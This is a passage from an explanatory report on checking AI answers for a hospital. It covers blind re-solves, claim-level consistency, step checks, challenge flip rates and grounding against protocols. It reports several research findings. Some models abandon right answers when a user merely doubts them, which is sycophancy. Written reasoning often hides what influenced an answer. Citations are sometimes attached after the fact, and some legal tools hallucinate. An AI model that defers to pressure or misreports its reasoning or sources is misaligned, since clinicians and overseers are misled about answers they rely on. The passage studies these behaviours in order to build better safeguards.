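The pattern also appears in questions about local rules. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

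Models that write differently may still make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) scored pairs of 38 models on how often they gave the same wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. Pairs whose replies to open-ended prompts were most alike in meaning averaged 0.141, and the least alike averaged 0.139. A measure of how well the texts compress together predicted shared errors better, with averages falling from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. The hospital would learn more by running candidate models on its own graded questions and counting the errors they share than by comparing how they write.

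Most of these studies used multiple-choice questions, which allow only a few wrong answers. Chen's results show a different problem with free answers. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when given options, but all the models failed on 10 of them when Chen removed the options. Those 10 include questions on which the models failed in different ways, and comparing their answers would catch those failures.

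Models can be wrong even when they all agree. When all four models on Liu's panel agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on one set of maths problems, but only 76.9% on graduate science and 70.2% on a test of broad knowledge. The last two figures may be too low, because something in Liu's set-up probably lowered the models' scores. The panel scored 45.8% overall on the knowledge test, while one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% when Chen ran it on a sample of the same test.

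Liu traced the shared science errors to the models applying the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another. Answers about hospital protocols are prone to the same mistake. If most published guidance recommends 48 hours and this hospital requires 72, every model that answers from its training will tend to answer 48. Only a comparison with the current protocol can show whether the answer is right.

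A second model helps more if it shares fewer of the 45 remaining errors. Suppose the hospital asks a second model to re-solve the questions behind the 810 passed answers, and its answers match 95% of the correct ones. The error overlap in the first row comes from Tan and colleagues, and the overlaps in the other rows are assumptions.

| Share of the 45 errors that the second model repeats | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Released error rate |
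|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 731 | 4 | 0.5% |
| One third | 742 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Two thirds | 757 | 30 | 4.0% |
| All | 772 | 45 | 5.8% |

Without the second model, 5.6% of released answers are wrong. A second model that made all the same errors as the first would raise that rate slightly, because it would hold back only correct answers.

### Summaries and advice

Five good summaries of one protocol will differ in wording, order and what they leave out. Grouping whole summaries by meaning would put each in its own group, so agreement would be zero. The hospital has to split the first answer into separate claims and measure agreement on each.

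Suppose a nurse asks an AI how to prepare a patient who is going home on a blood thinner. The hospital has the AI answer the question five more times without showing it the first answer, then records whether each new answer supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim in the first. The counts in this example are invented.

| Claim in the first answer | Support | Contradict | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
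| Check kidney function before discharge | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the patient an alert card | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Tell the patient to avoid ibuprofen | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Phone the patient within seven days | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Among the attempts that mention each claim, support is 100% for the first three and 20% for the last. The 80% average obscures the claim most likely to be wrong, so the hospital should score the whole answer by its weakest important claim. The two attempts that do not mention the alert card are weak evidence against it, since a short summary may omit it. For claims that few attempts mention, the hospital can ask a separate blind question, such as "When should the ward phone the patient?" rather than "Should the ward phone within seven days?", which reveals the first answer.

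The comparison also has to cover points that appear in the fresh answers but not in the first. If four of the five fresh answers include an instruction for the nurse to stop another medicine and the first answer doesn't mention it, every claim in the table could pass while the most important instruction is missing. All this takes more work than checking a short answer. A summary with 12 claims and five fresh attempts needs 60 comparisons, and each one can be wrong.

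Claim-level checking is less well tested than checking short answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence in both short and long answers. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) combines fine-grained comparison with different models, so that one model's systematic errors do not determine the result. Splitting an answer into claims does not address those errors if the same model makes every attempt.

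Advice is harder still, because two different plans can both be acceptable. Computer programs pose a similar problem, since they can differ in every line and still do the same job, so Liu grouped them by whether they gave identical outputs on the same inputs. When all the programs for a task behaved alike, 95.2% passed separate tests, compared with 52.9% when they didn't. The hospital could compare advice the same way by checking what each version would have the nurse do for several invented patients, such as a frail 80-year-old with poor kidney function. Differences in wording don't matter if the versions lead to the same actions, but a pharmacist should see the case if they lead to different doses.

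## Checking the reasoning and challenging the answer

A blind re-solve compares final answers and ignores the written reasoning. Two other checks examine the first answer directly: a step check goes through its reasoning one step at a time, and a challenge disputes the answer to see whether the model keeps it. Both can catch errors that fresh attempts would repeat. But both show the checking model the first answer, so that answer's wording can affect the result.

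### Checking the steps

Suppose a nurse asks how much of an antibiotic to give a patient who weighs 62 kg. The assistant answers 930 mg and explains its answer in four steps, using an invented protocol:

1. The protocol allows 15 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg.
2. The patient weighs 62 kg.
3. 15 × 62 = 930.
4. 930 mg is below the maximum, so the dose is 930 mg.

Steps 1 and 2 are premises, which the assistant took from the protocol and the nurse's question. Steps 3 and 4 follow from earlier steps. A step check lists the premises, recomputes whatever a program can compute, and alters a premise to see whether the conclusion changes as it should.

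Listing the premises helps because a checker does better when it sees only what a step depends on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models name the earlier steps that each step of a maths solution relied on. A model then checked each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. It identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately this way than when it was shown everything written so far. The models date from 2024 and the problems were all mathematical, so the gain on protocol questions may differ.

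The method also separates a faulty step from a step that follows correctly from an earlier error. If the assistant had written 15 × 62 = 830, step 4 would still follow from step 3, but the dose would be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call step 4 an accumulation error, and a reviewer can go straight to step 3. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) addresses a related problem in which a checker accepts a later step because it treats a bad earlier one as correct. Its method discards each step that fails, so no later step can rely on it.

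Different kinds of steps need different checks. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system that looks up outside evidence for factual claims and translates logical steps into constraints for a solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true at once. In the hospital example, a calculator is enough to check step 3 and the nurse's message is enough to check step 2, but checking step 1 requires the current protocol.

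To test a changed premise, the hospital could ask the question again in a new conversation with a weight of 80 kg. The right dose is then the maximum, 1,000 mg, because 15 × 80 is 1,200. An assistant that still answers 930 mg is ignoring the weight, and one that answers 1,200 mg is ignoring the maximum. If the hospital instead changes only an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the ward, the answer should stay at 930 mg. A good premise to change first is one the assistant called decisive in its written reasoning, which is how *Position* (2026) builds its test.

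Often nobody has the right answer to the altered question. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, avoid needing one by changing a premise, changing it back, and checking whether the original answer returns. This tests only consistency. An assistant that said 830 mg at the start and again at the end would pass, and so would one that ignored the weight and said 930 mg all three times. When a program can calculate the right answer to the altered question, the hospital should also check the assistant's middle answer against it.

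The altered question should state the new fact outright, such as "The patient weighs 80 kg." In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect on coding questions that did this. They scored less than half as well on true "what if" questions, where they first had to infer unstated facts from what had already happened. Newer models still have trouble with long, open-ended scenarios. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the best score, at only 64.62, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11. If the altered question is much harder than the original, a failure may be only weak evidence against the original answer.

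### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The steps a model writes down may not be how it reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the question influences the answer through the written steps. A model can instead answer directly from the question and write plausible steps that had no effect on the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one option. They keep the cases where the hint changed the answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of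 hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint invited the model to agree with someone's suggested answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. A nurse who writes "It's 48 hours, isn't it?" is giving the assistant this kind of hint.

Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, which they produce before replying, but in only about 28.6% of the answer text. A hospital that checks only the explanation in the answer may miss influences that appear in the thinking text. The exact figures depend on the counting method, since three ways of classifying the same replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

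Another test is to plant an error in the reasoning and see whether the model follows it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions from a small model, Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The maths errors were numerical and the others were verbal, but swapping the error types did not remove the pattern. Verbal errors misled the model in 6.5% of cases on the easy maths, and numerical errors misled it in 64.5% on hard arithmetic.

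The model mostly reached the right answer on easy questions regardless of the written step, but the step often affected its answer on hard ones. If larger models behave the same way, a failed step should lower the score more when the question is hard. Another small model that Jia and Mu tested, which had learned from a model trained specifically to reason, followed planted errors less often.

A judge model can't reliably pick out the steps that mattered in a solution by reading them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied maths solutions written by small models. They measured a step's importance by having the model finish the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. In one geometry solution, two sentences in which the model wondered whether it had made a mistake looked almost interchangeable. The first had no effect,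 but the second raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. Judge models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. Training a judge for the task helped a great deal on solutions with wrong final answers, but much less on those with right ones.

### What a step check can still show

A sound argument supports its conclusion even if the model wrote it after choosing the answer. If the protocol allows 15 mg per kilogram, the patient weighs 62 kg and no other rule applies, then 930 mg is the right dose. Checking each step can confirm the dose without showing how the model arrived at it.

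The condition that no other rule applies is easy to overlook. If the protocol also halves the dose for patients with poor kidney function and this patient is one of them, all four steps can pass even though the dose is twice what it should be. The hospital should therefore check that the list of premises includes every condition in the protocol, and treat a missing condition as a failure.

A failed step shows that the stated argument is broken, but the answer may still be right. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) includes a transcript in which Claude Haiku 4.5 tracks a number through 54 rounds of a simple program and says whether it ends above or below 93.5. The model calculated a final value of 93 and answered "smaller". The true value was 87, so the answer was right even though the calculation was wrong.

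Changing a premise avoids much of the problem of unfaithful reasoning because it tests what the assistant does when the facts change. If the dose stays at 930 mg when the patient's weight is changed to 80 kg, the assistant isn't using the weight properly, no matter how carefully it explained the calculation.

### Challenges that apply only social pressure

An answer holds if the model keeps it after a challenge and flips if the model changes it. The flip rate is the share of answers that flip, reported separately for right and wrong answers.

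Asking "Are you sure?" adds no information about antibiotics or isolation rules. The model may check its work and find a real mistake, or it may defer, treating the doubt as a sign that the user knows better. The changed answer looks the same in both cases. Deferring like this is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Training on human approval is a likely cause, since Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes prefer a wrong but agreeable answer to a correct one. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models in this way and found that they often changed their answers and became less accurate overall.

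Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted corrections separately from new errors when models changed their answers. They gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a test set designed to limit overlap with training data. After each first answer, they replied "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another, with no further information. The table gives the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right.

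| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

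Gemini 3 Pro gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, both when the user asked if it was sure and when the user said it was wrong, so a changed answer was some evidence of an error. GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked if it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, giving up right answers more often when told it was wrong.

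The study doesn't report how often a wrong answer changed to a different wrong answer, so the full flip rate for wrong answers is unknown. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 kept 61 right answers and did not correct 61 wrong ones. If it kept all of those wrong answers unchanged, only half of the answers it kept were right, compared with two thirds of all answers before the challenge. In that case, keeping an answer would have been a reason for a gate to lower that answer's score.

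Saadat and Nemzer also combine the results into one robustness score. It gives one point for losing a right answer and one for correcting a wrong answer, so it equals the average of the model's accuracy before and after the challenge. A gate needs the separate counts to distinguish lost answers from corrected ones.

### Challenges that argue for another answer

A counter-argument gives the model something to evaluate, such as "This patient has poor kidney function, and the protocol halves the dose in that case." If the argument is true, the model may be right to change its answer. But language models can also write plausible arguments for wrong answers, and other models often accept them.

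Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured how often this happens. They sampled 2,052 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects and told each of seven models to write an argument of one to ten sentences for each wrong option. In a fresh session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it one of the arguments, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice, and had it answer again. They did not tell the model it was wrong or ask whether it was sure.

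The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The average flip rate hardly changed with the length of the argument. But telling the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. If the hospital uses a dissenting answer from the blind re-solve as a counter-argument, it should therefore not tell the model who wrote it.

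Flip rates also depended on the subject, averaging 20.9% across the models for elementary mathematics, 69.2% for virology and 80.8% for moral disputes. The hospital would need separate rates for dose calculations and for questions about ward policy, where it may be easier to argue plausibly for another answer.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the same models might change their answers less often when they can reason before replying. They also tested only answers that were right at first. The results show how easily a bad argument can make a model abandon a right answer, but not whether an answer the model keeps when challenged is more likely to be right. That also depends on how often models keep wrong answers.

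Showing both answers side by side in a new conversation, without saying which came first, may make the comparison fairer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), as cited by Nikeghbal and colleagues, found that models often gave in to a counter-argument in conversation even when they could pick the right answer with the two side by side.

### Comparing a challenge with a neutral question

Models sometimes change their answers just because someone asks again. Huang and Zhang measured this with a neutral control that replays the question and the model's answer, then asks for a final answer with a request that begins "To settle it one way or the other". The challenged version adds only one line, such as "I don't think your answer is right." The effect of the line is the flip rate (the share of answers that change) with it minus the flip rate without it. On the longest calculations in one set, Claude Haiku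 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without being challenged.

The study covered about 760,000 of these replays on eleven models. One question set contained 240 short moral stories with no agreed right answer. GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose by 38.1 points when the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, but by only 4.7 points when the user simply doubted the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. Across ten models, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no relation to the ranking under plain disputes (average correlation −0.01), so a flip rate measured with one kind of challenge is a poor guide to the other.

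The other set used arithmetic programs, so Huang and Zhang could tell whether each flip was towards the correct answer. The confident opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51.1 points. The model often redid the calculation. New numerical work appeared in 15% of its replies in the control and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer.

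Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse when given the same opinion, abandoning right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When its reply showed no working, it flipped 98% of the time. In the 54-round example above, it wrote that it would recalculate "more carefully" but showed no calculation, gave a new wrong value of 94 and changed its right answer to a wrong one. The hospital could give more weight to a flip that comes with new working, but it would have to check for the working itself and ignore any promise to recalculate.

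The original working can also affect how a model responds to a challenge. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a derivation with one corrupted round and presented it as the model's own. When the user disputed the answer, the model was 29 to 41 points less likely to correct it than when it saw only the wrong value and verdict. A correct derivation protected right answers too. Some of that protection came from appearance, since filler text that merely claimed someone had checked the work recovered between a third and three quarters of it. Removing the working before a challenge makes wrong answers easier to correct but may also make right ones easier to overturn. The hospital should test challenges with and without the working on graded answers.

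GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, changed its answer only twice in 24,000 replays on the moral stories. Those stories can't show whether it would also keep a wrong answer, and the researchers did not run it on the arithmetic set. If a model never changes its answer, challenging it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The hospital's 810 answers

The blind re-solve passed 810 of the hospital's answers, 765 right and 45 wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital now challenges each of them, and that 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones stay the same.

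| Result of the challenge | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 612 | 18 | 630 | 97.1% |
| Flips | 153 | 27 | 180 | 85.0% |

If the answer holds, the odds rule multiplies the earlier odds of 17 to 1 by 80 ÷ 40 = 2, giving 34 to 1. If it flips, the rule multiplies them by 20 ÷ 60, or one third, which cancels the evidence from the blind re-solve and returns the odds to the base rate of 17 to 3.

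If the hospital released only the answers the model kept when challenged, the error rate among released answers would fall from 5.6% to 2.9%, and coverage would fall from 81% to 63%. Of the 180 answers the model changed, 153 were originally right, so a change calls for another check, such as a look at the current protocol. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't release the replacement answers. Whether criticism can help a model improve an answer is a separate question.

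The assumption about wrong answers may be optimistic, because errors that the model repeats can pass every check that relies only on that model. Huang and Zhang found that challenges moved answers on the moral stories about 40 points more when the model's own attempts were divided than when they all agreed. Answers that pass a blind re-solve come mostly from the group where the attempts agreed. The next table keeps the hold rate for right answers at 80% and varies the number of wrong answers that hold.

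| Wrong answers that hold | Share right among answers that hold | Share right among answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 45 | 97.1% | 85.0% |
| 36 of 45 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 43 of 45 | 93.4% | 98.7% |

In the second row, the hospital learns nothing from the challenge. In the third, a flipped answer is more likely to be right than one that held, so a gate that gave higher scores to answers that held would favour the ones more likely to be wrong.

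### Measuring flip rates before using them

The design rule is to measure flip rates separately for right and wrong answers, for each model, before giving any weight to whether an answer holds when challenged. The hospital should use graded answers that have already passed the blind re-solve, because those are the answers it will challenge. It also needs enough wrong answers for a precise estimate. If 18 of 45 wrong answers hold, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 55%, so holding might multiply the odds that an answer is right by as little as 1.5 or as much as 3.

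The hospital should also run the same graded answers through the neutral control. Suppose 92% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones stay the same when the hospital asks again. The odds that an answer is right would then rise by a factor of 1.3 if it stayed the same, compared with 2 under the challenge, so the added line is useful. If both gave the same ratio, the hospital could use the neutral question and avoid the risk of measuring deference.

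In both versions, the model should restate its full answer. A yes-or-no question can distort the count, because Huang and Zhang found that pressure often shifts replies towards "no" whichever way the question is phrased. The hospital should also use the same wording for every challenge, and repeat the measurement if it changes the wording or the model. In their tests, two wordings of the same polite dispute differed by about 20 points in their effect on Claude Sonnet 5. If the model keeps right and wrong answers equally often, the hospital can drop the challenge and save 810 model calls a day.

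## Checking an answer against its sources

Fresh attempts and challenges can both miss an error that the model has learned, but comparing the answer with the current protocol can catch it. An assistant needs this comparison, called a grounding check, even when it has the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for summarising a supplied document. Even the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

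Assume for now that the checker may read every protocol, including the restricted ones.

### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Suppose a nurse asks how to give a certain painkiller after surgery. The assistant replies: "Give the first dose within an hour of surgery and repeat it every six hours. Record a pain score before each dose. Switch to tablets once the patient can swallow. Do not exceed 4,000 mg in 24 hours." The drug and its protocol are invented. The check has four steps:

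1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false alone. "Repeat it every six hours" becomes "Repeat the painkiller every six hours after surgery", because "it" means nothing outside the original sentence. Each claim must also keep its conditions, such as "for adults over 50 kg".
2. Find the passage for each claim. The checker starts with the one the answer cites and searches the rest of the protocol if that doesn't settle the matter.
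3. Judge each claim. The passage supports it if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. The passage contradicts it if both cannot be true. Otherwise the passage doesn't address it.
4. Combine the verdicts into one score for the answer.

| Claim | Citation in the answer | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose within an hour | Section 2 | The same rule | Supported |
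| Repeat every six hours | Section 3 | The same rule | Supported |
| Record a pain score before each dose | Section 4 | The same rule | Supported |
| Switch to tablets once the patient can swallow | None | The same rule, in Section 6 | Supported |
| No more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours | Section 3 | An interval but no maximum, there or elsewhere | Not addressed |

The last claim is unsupported, though it may still be true. If the checker had found a maximum of 3,000 mg in an appendix, the verdict would be "contradicted", which is worse. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, make the same distinction for legal answers and recommend carefully verifying contradicted claims, ideally with experts.

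Splitting a summary into sentences matters because a checker that reads it whole tends to pass it when only one detail is wrong. Hobbs and Hinson compared multi-sentence summaries with their news articles, and 57 of the summaries were unsupported. A single model reading each summary whole caught 21 of the 57. Their own system, which also checks each sentence separately, caught 33 and missed 24.

### Citation precision and citation recall

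Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. The painkiller answer has four citations, and three of them support their claims, so its precision is 75%. Three of its five claims have a supporting citation, so its recall is 60%. The claim about tablets lowers recall because it has no citation for the nurse to follow, even though the protocol supports it.

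Precision is easy to inflate. If the assistant had cited only Section 2, its precision would be 100% and its recall 20%. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks how long a character in *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months", the only fact requested.

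### Why the average misleads

The protocol supports four of the five claims, so the average is 80%. As in the blood-thinner example, the average hides the most important problem, which here is a dose that could injure a patient. Averages across many answers can mislead in the same way. The best system that Das and colleagues tested on European data protection law combined keyword search with GPT-5 and made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim.

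A minimum rule gives the whole answer the score of its weakest claim. The alternative is to weight each claim by the harm an error could do:

**grounding score = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ**

Here sᵢ is 1 if the protocol supports claim i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the claim's weight. Suppose the hospital gives the maximum dose a weight of 10, the interval a weight of 3 and the other claims a weight of 1 each.

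| Answer | Average | Minimum | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose unsupported | 0.80 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Only the pain-score claim unsupported | 0.80 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Maximum dose unsupported, with 40 more supported minor claims | 0.98 | 0 | 0.82 |

The weights separate the first two answers, which the average and the minimum cannot do. But in a long answer, enough supported minor claims can outweigh an unsupported dose, and a gate with a threshold of 0.80 would then release the answer.

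The minimum rule doesn't have that problem, but it is very sensitive to the checker's mistakes. If a checker accepts 89% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it accepts all five claims in a fully supported answer only 56% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to apply the minimum rule only to claims that could cause harm, such as doses, intervals and exceptions, and to average the rest. With two such claims per answer, 79% of fully supported answers would pass the minimum rule.

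Checkers may be least accurate on the claims that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and the overall scores did not show this gap. The hospital should therefore measure its checker's accuracy on claims about doses separately.

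### Real sources that do not support the claim

Section 3 exists, is current and covers the right drug, so a check that only follows the link would accept the maximum dose given in the answer. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem with AI tools from the legal research companies Westlaw and LexisNexis. The defender said the tools often cited real cases that didn't support the principle in the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine how each consequential claim relates to its authority, including whether the authority applies at the relevant date and place.

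An answer can match the words in its source and still be wrong, because the source may mention a claim only to reject it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that LexisNexis's tool described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as law, citing a case in which the court had struck the ban down. In a hospital, an answer that gives a limit of "4,000 mg" could match a document that lists that figure among withdrawn limits.

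You can test for this failure by giving the checker one claim and the cited passage with its heading and surrounding paragraphs, but not the rest of the answer. The checker should return a verdict and the exact words that justify it, and a program should confirm that those words are in the passage. If the checker still accepts the claim after you change 4,000 to 3,000, it isn't comparing the number with the source.

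### Citations attached after the answer

A citation can support a claim without having contributed to it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model had the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause it. They call it post-rationalization when the model answers from memory and then picks a passage that seems to fit. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for support.

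*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that copying a few words of a model's answer into another passage can make the model cite that passage instead. In one example, a small open model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited a passage about him. When the researchers copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available. This method changed 9% to 15% of the model's citations on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

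Wallat and colleagues reported post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations, but they did not repeat the test with nothing planted, a control that Khan and Bhuyan later added. The control can change the result completely. In one variant, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited the same passage every time before the change, so the alteration had not made the citation more likely.

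A hospital can test for dependence by removing the cited passage and asking again. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, give a procedure that works for any piece of supplied information:

1. Take an answer that agrees with the passage.
2. Remove the passage, keep everything else the same, and ask four more times.
3. If at most one of the four attempts repeats the answer, the answer depended on the passage. If three or four repeat it, it didn't. Two repeats give no verdict.

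To test whether the six-hour interval depends on Section 3, the hospital would remove that section and any other passage that states the same rule. It should also ask the question four times with Section 3 in place, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary variation between answers for dependence on the section.

If the assistant still answers "six hours" without the passage, that alone shouldn't fail the answer, because the protocol supports it. But an assistant that answers from memory may keep saying six after the hospital changes the interval to eight. Because the test measures the assistant more than any one answer, the hospital could run it on a sample of questions each month and after any protocol change.

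Asking the model what it relied on is a poor substitute for checking its answer against the sources. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. The models' statements about whether they had relied on the suggestion had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50.

### Passages too thin to answer the question

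A search can return five passages about the right painkiller without returning its maximum dose. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that hallucination is likely when a model answers from sparse facts instead of abstaining. Models also vary in how readily they abstain. Khan and Bhuyan gave four models the same passages and told them to reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient. The models did so on 15% to 52% of questions.

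The hospital can test whether the passages contain enough information before the checker sees the answer. The checker uses only the question to list the facts a full answer needs, in this case the first dose, the interval, the maximum and any exceptions. It then marks which of them the passages contain. If the maximum is missing, the hospital either searches again or asks the AI to answer only from the passages and leave the maximum out.

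To find out whether the test works, the hospital can take questions whose passages are sufficient to answer them, delete the sentence containing a needed fact, and count how often the checker notices. It should also count how often the assistant supplies the missing fact anyway.

### Several copies of one original

Suppose the checker finds 4,000 mg on a ward poster, a training slide and an intranet page. If someone copied all three from a withdrawn protocol, they are one piece of evidence. If the base rate is 17 to 3 and one supporting document triples the odds that the claim is right, the odds rule shows how much counting the copies separately would matter. Three independent documents would raise the odds to 153 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. Three copies should raise them only to 17 to 1, a probability of 94.4%.

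The hospital can trace each document back to its origin using version numbers, issue dates, "adapted from" notes, long runs of identical wording or a shared typing error. It can then set aside the original and everything derived from it, and see whether any other document supports the claim. If none does, the original and its copies count as one source, and the checker should compare the claim with the current version of the original.

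Hobbs and Hinson's system also treats multiple pieces of evidence from the same origin as one. They haven't shown how well this works, because their benchmark supplies only one source text for each claim.

### How accurate the checkers are

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given text. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. The benchmark scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. In November 2026, the best published system averaged 79.45% and Hobbs and Hinson's system averaged 79.51%, a statistical tie.

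Their system combines three commercial models, which they call readers. The table gives average rates across the datasets. The last column uses the odds rule to show how much a "supported" verdict multiplies the odds that the claim is supported. Reader C's figures come from a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Effect of a pass on the odds |
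|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% | × 2.7 |
| Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% | × 2.6 |
| Reader C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | × 3.9 |
| Combined system | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% | × 3.6 |

The balanced accuracies are within about two points of each other, but Readers A and B let through a third of unsupported claims, while Reader C lets through only a fifth. For claims about a dose, the hospital would probably prefer Reader C and accept more false alarms.

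Accuracy also depends heavily on the material. The combined system scored 90.6% on one dataset and 60.0% on another, where the leading published systems scored about as low. A simple rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. Such a rule can wrongly reject a claim if, for example, it doesn't recognise 4 g as 4,000 mg.

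The most useful result for a gate is that when Readers A and B both found a claim supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, compared with a base rate of 78%. They agreed this way on only a fifth of the claims.

Hobbs and Hinson sell the system and keep its code closed, but they released its predictions so others can check the score. The benchmark's labels are public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

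### Legal research tools in 2024 and since

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale ran the best-known test of grounding in a profession. They registered 202 legal questions in advance and ran them between March and May 2024 on three commercial tools that search a legal database before answering. The questions covered general doctrine, law that varies by place or date, false premises and simple facts. The researchers scored every response by hand. Another scorer, using only the written criteria, regraded 48 responses and agreed with the original scores on 85.4% of them.

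"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. A correct answer without citations for its key claims counted as incomplete. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions, incomplete on 18% and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42%, incomplete on 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection, was incomplete on 62% and hallucinated on more than one in six.

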